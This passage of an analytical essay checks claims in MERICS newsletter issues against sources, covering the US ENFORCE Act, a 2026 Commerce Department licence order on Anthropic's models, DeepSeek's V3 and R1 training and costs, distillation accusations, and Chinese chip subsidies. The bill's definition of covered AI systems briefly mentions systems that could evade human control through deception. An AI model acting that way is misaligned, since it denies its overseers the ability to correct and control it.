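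Each company's argument suited its business, since OpenAI sold access to closed models and Meta gave its Llama models away. Arcesati made this point in the signed analysis and expected interest groups within Big Tech to "use the China card" in their lobbying. The software industry association SIIA argued in a similar way against the ENFORCE Act, the bill at the centre of the story, warning that export licences for AI models would hold back American firms and could help their foreign rivals.

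The bill would have allowed the Commerce Department to require such licences. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *ENFORCE Act Bill Summary* (2024) argued that the department could stop exports of advanced chips but lacked clear authority over the AI systems themselves. MERICS cited the summary under "Foreign Affairs", as if it came from the journal of that name. The committee's chairman, Michael McCaul, had introduced the bill, so the summary is advocacy.

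AGORA's *ENFORCE Act* (2024), which reproduces the bill as introduced, defines a system as "covered" if it could make weapons of mass destruction much easier to build, automate cyberattacks, or evade human control through deception. A model would count even if its developer had added safeguards, or if it gained the ability only through foreseeable changes by someone else. The bill would also have let the government require Americans to get a licence before helping a Chinese laboratory develop such a system. MERICS did not mention this provision.

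MERICS wrote that the bill would probably exempt open-source models. McCaul promised controls on closed systems that would not affect open-source models, but the bill as introduced has no such exemption. It also allows licence requirements for items outside the existing controls. The committee amended the bill before voting on it, so the final version may have been clearer.

The vote on the bill was 43 to 3, on 22 May 2024. LegiScan's *US HB8315* (2024) records no action after that, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. MERICS wrote that Congress was "working through the details" in late August 2024, three months after the last recorded action.

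The US government twice tried to control access to AI models. The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 covered the weights of some unpublished models, but the Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered the US company Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the order unprecedented. The department lifted it on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report malicious use, according to *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

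The legal basis was doubtful. According to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, handing over a model's weights probably counts as releasing technology, but a user who types a question receives only an answer, and existing rules treat cloud computing as a service outside the controls. The ENFORCE Act, which mentioned services relating to covered systems, might have closed this gap.

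MERICS was therefore right that US controls could move from chips to models, though the change came through a letter to one company. The order also shut out Europeans along with everyone else, which is a bigger concern for the newsletter's main readers than anything in the item about the bill.

### From Llama to Chinese models

MERICS also stated in issue 13/2024, without citing a specific source, that most Chinese models were built on Meta's Llama architecture. This could mean that companies copied the model's layout and trained their own weights from scratch, or that they started from Meta's weights. The second would be a much deeper dependence, because they would also be using the results of Meta's training.

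DeepSeek had already changed its model design with V2, earlier in 2024, and it kept that design for V3. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text it processes, which greatly reduces the computing it needs.

In June 2024, OpenAI decided to block Chinese developers. MERICS guessed that the company was preparing for more restrictions, but cited no evidence of this motive. The block probably mattered less than it seemed, because Chinese developers already had the home market largely to themselves. *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence*, a separate MERICS report (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, 2025), noted that China had banned leading Western models soon after their release.

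By 2026 American companies were building on Chinese models, and in April two committees of the US House of Representatives began investigating the practice. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) names the coding tool Cursor's model Composer 2, which reportedly builds on an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Senator Cotton's office pointed to an Airbnb chatbot that runs on Qwen, Alibaba's model family, and repeated an estimate that nearly 80 percent of US start-ups build applications on Chinese models. That estimate is hard to believe for start-ups as a whole, given how many pay for closed American models.

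These models are attractive partly because companies can run the published weights on their own servers without paying the developer a fee. In the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the committee chairmen acknowledged that the models can be capable, cheap and easy to customise.

Zuckerberg's argument has aged badly in one respect, because openness turned out to be at least as useful to China as to the United States. *China's AI competition strategy*, a 2026 MERICS comment, put seven Chinese models at the top of the ten best open-weight models. Downloads of Chinese models from Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing them, overtook those of American models in late 2025.

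### Issue 2/2025: DeepSeek's R1

Issue 2/2025 came out on 30 January 2025, three days after DeepSeek's new model sent US technology shares down. Nvidia lost 589 billion dollars in market value in one day, which MERICS described as the largest one-day loss for any company. MERICS took the reaction as a sign of how central the US-Chinese AI race had become. A simpler explanation is that investors feared developers would need fewer chips.

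MERICS wrote that DeepSeek had trained R1 on "only about 2,000" Nvidia H800 chips, but that figure is for V3, an earlier model released in December 2024. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training V3 on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. DeepSeek then made R1 by further training the base version of V3.

DeepSeek described that further training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In the first experiment, which produced a model called R1-Zero, the base model wrote 16 answers to each question in mathematics, programming or logic. A program checked the answers, and training made the better ones more likely. The score of each answer was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right and the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each right answer then scores about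 +1.73 and each wrong one about -0.58. (DeepSeek also rewarded the correct format, which this example ignores.)

This method raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, from 15.6 to 77.9 percent without anyone having to write out worked solutions. But R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek used several more rounds of training, including on examples in a more conversational style, to produce R1.

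The 5.6 million dollar cost given for V3 is its 2.788 million chip hours multiplied by an assumed rent of two dollars an hour. DeepSeek stated that this leaves out earlier research and experiments. *LLMs4All* (2025) puts the cost of training GPT-4 at an estimated 50 to 100 million dollars. Chip hours are a more reliable comparison. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.84 million hours on stronger chips, eleven times as many as V3, for similar or worse results. MERICS's phrase "a fraction of the cost" is fair for V3's final training run, but nobody outside DeepSeek can say the same of the whole project.

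MERICS claimed that R1 beat the best models, such as OpenAI's o1, on several tests of reasoning, coding and mathematics. *LLMs4All* describes R1 and o1 as on par in reasoning, which is the safer summary. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME 2024, but DeepSeek admitted that the model could not use tools such as search engines and was not much better than V3 at software engineering. In March 2025, R1 ranked sixth on Chatbot Arena, where users vote on pairs of answers without knowing which models wrote them. It was a very strong model, but MERICS's opening claim that it "outperforms Western competitors" was too broad.

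The item also quoted Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in Davos that China would not "engage in unrestrained international competition" in AI. China set up a 60 billion yuan (8.2 billion dollar) state-backed AI fund in the same period, so the remark was partly aimed at foreign audiences. But it fits what many Chinese companies did next. By 2026, MERICS saw them offering decent, cheap models to as many users as possible and leaving the most expensive end of the market to American firms.

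### Did the controls bite later?

Arcesati argued in issue 2/2025 that DeepSeek's success was "not a lesson on the failure of export controls", because controls take time to work and Chinese companies had been able to stockpile Nvidia chips before the US tightened its rules in October 2023. The V3 report supports her, since DeepSeek trained the model on H800 chips, which Nvidia could sell to China until then. DeepSeek's chief executive also said that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

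*Rethinking LLM Advancement* instead concludes from V3 that controls cannot completely prevent a country from building models close to the best. The two views are compatible, because controls can slow Chinese developers without stopping them. The dispute is over how much controls slow them.

MERICS expected the existing controls and the new rule of January 2025 to "only bite later", provided the US enforced them. The US government withdrew the new rule four months after issuing it, before it could have the expected effect. From April 2025, Nvidia needed a licence to sell the H20, the strongest AI chip it could still sell to China, and the government intended to refuse most applications. Later that year the government let sales resume, and in December President Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell its more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

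Chang and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that China was closing in on the US in AI models, although hardware problems still held back wider use of the models. In its 2026 comment, MERICS treated OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the state-of-the-art providers but did not estimate how far behind the Chinese models were.

If the export controls had been about to start working, the gap should have widened, and neither text reports that it did. But the forecast has not had a fair test, because Washington dropped or loosened many of the controls that were expected to have this effect.

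Distillation makes the test even harder. A developer distils a stronger model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. This requires access to the stronger model but saves much of the work of building one. By the time issue 2/2025 appeared, OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of using its models in this way. DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which happened to contain many answers written by OpenAI models.

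The accusations have since spread to other companies. In July 2026 the White House's science director said that Moonshot may have run a covert platform for large-scale distillation, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation into Security Risks* (2026). The committee counts distillation among the illicit means China is using to try to catch up with American laboratories. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* attributes V3's performance partly to DeepSeek's own advances in model design and training. Stricter chip controls alone would not stop distillation or advances of this kind.

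### Issue 16/2025: cheap electricity for Chinese chips

By November 2025 Beijing was restricting American chips too. In issue 16/2025, MERICS wrote that the Chinese government had reportedly told state-funded data centres to get rid of foreign AI chips. Centres less than 30 percent complete were to remove chips already in use. The order could affect many data centres, because most in China have some state funding.

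According to MERICS, Chinese chips need an estimated 30 to 50 percent more electricity than an H20 for the same output, and data centres that use them can get a discount of up to 50 percent on their power. MERICS attributed the discount to "the government", but the headline of the Chinese article in its source list mentions Guizhou and other places, so local authorities seem to be paying.

If an H20 costs 100 yuan in electricity at full price, a Chinese chip doing the same work uses power worth 130 to 150 yuan. At half price the operator pays 65 to 75 yuan. The result depends heavily on the discount:

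| Discount on electricity | Operator's bill with Chinese chips (H20 at full price = 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 130 to 150 |
| 20 percent | 104 to 120 |
| One third | 87 to 100 |
| 50 percent | 65 to 75 |

An operator therefore breaks even at a discount of 23 to 33 percent. A discount of "up to" 50 percent could leave one data centre with a large saving and another with a higher bill. The discount does not reduce electricity use. At half price, the local government or the power company has to cover the remaining 65 to 75 yuan.

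The calculation covers only power. It assumes equal output, but a data centre may need to buy more Chinese chips to reach it. Chang and colleagues noted that Huawei's chips were cheaper than Nvidia's, but that Chinese server systems needed far more chips to match Nvidia's performance. If electricity makes up a tenth of a data centre's total costs, the largest discount saves 2.5 to 3.5 percent of the total, and a small increase in hardware spending would cancel that saving. A centre that replaces working H20s has also already paid for them.

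Huawei's chips also had performance problems that electricity discounts do not fix. The chips crashed frequently, according to Chang and colleagues, and developers hesitated to rewrite their programs, most of which they had written for Nvidia's software. DeepSeek considered the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best AI chip at the time, inadequate for training.

Arcesati commented in issue 16/2025 that China "tolerates inefficiency" and accepts enormous losses for strategic goals, whereas data centres in the US met public resistance. She called such resistance unthinkable in an authoritarian country.

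Her comment seems to conflict with issue 2/2025, where MERICS suggested that scarcity was forcing China to become more efficient. Chang and colleagues resolve most of the conflict. The Chinese state spends heavily on chips, including 340 billion yuan in the latest round of its main semiconductor fund, but leaves AI models mostly to private companies. Those companies have to use chips sparingly because the subsidised chip industry cannot yet supply enough of them.

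Limited manufacturing capacity held back China's supply of AI chips. In mid-2025 SMIC was the only Chinese company able to make advanced 7-nanometre chips, and Huawei had access to up to 70 percent of that capacity. Other Chinese designers had to compete for the rest. China also could not yet make the fast memory that AI chips need, and Huawei reportedly relied partly on stocks from South Korea. In 2024 Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips in China, while Nvidia sold more than a million H20s there.

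In issue 16/2025, MERICS said Nvidia still had about 54 percent of the Chinese market. It therefore thought Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was exaggerating when he warned of a fall from 95 percent to zero. MERICS's 54 percent and Huang's zero may measure different things, since a company's share of the whole year's sales can stay high for months after new orders stop.

Arcesati saw the order as a sign that China would accept almost any sacrifice to build up domestic suppliers, not that it could do without Nvidia. Those suppliers were still far behind Nvidia, with Huawei selling fewer than one AI chip for every five H20s in 2024.
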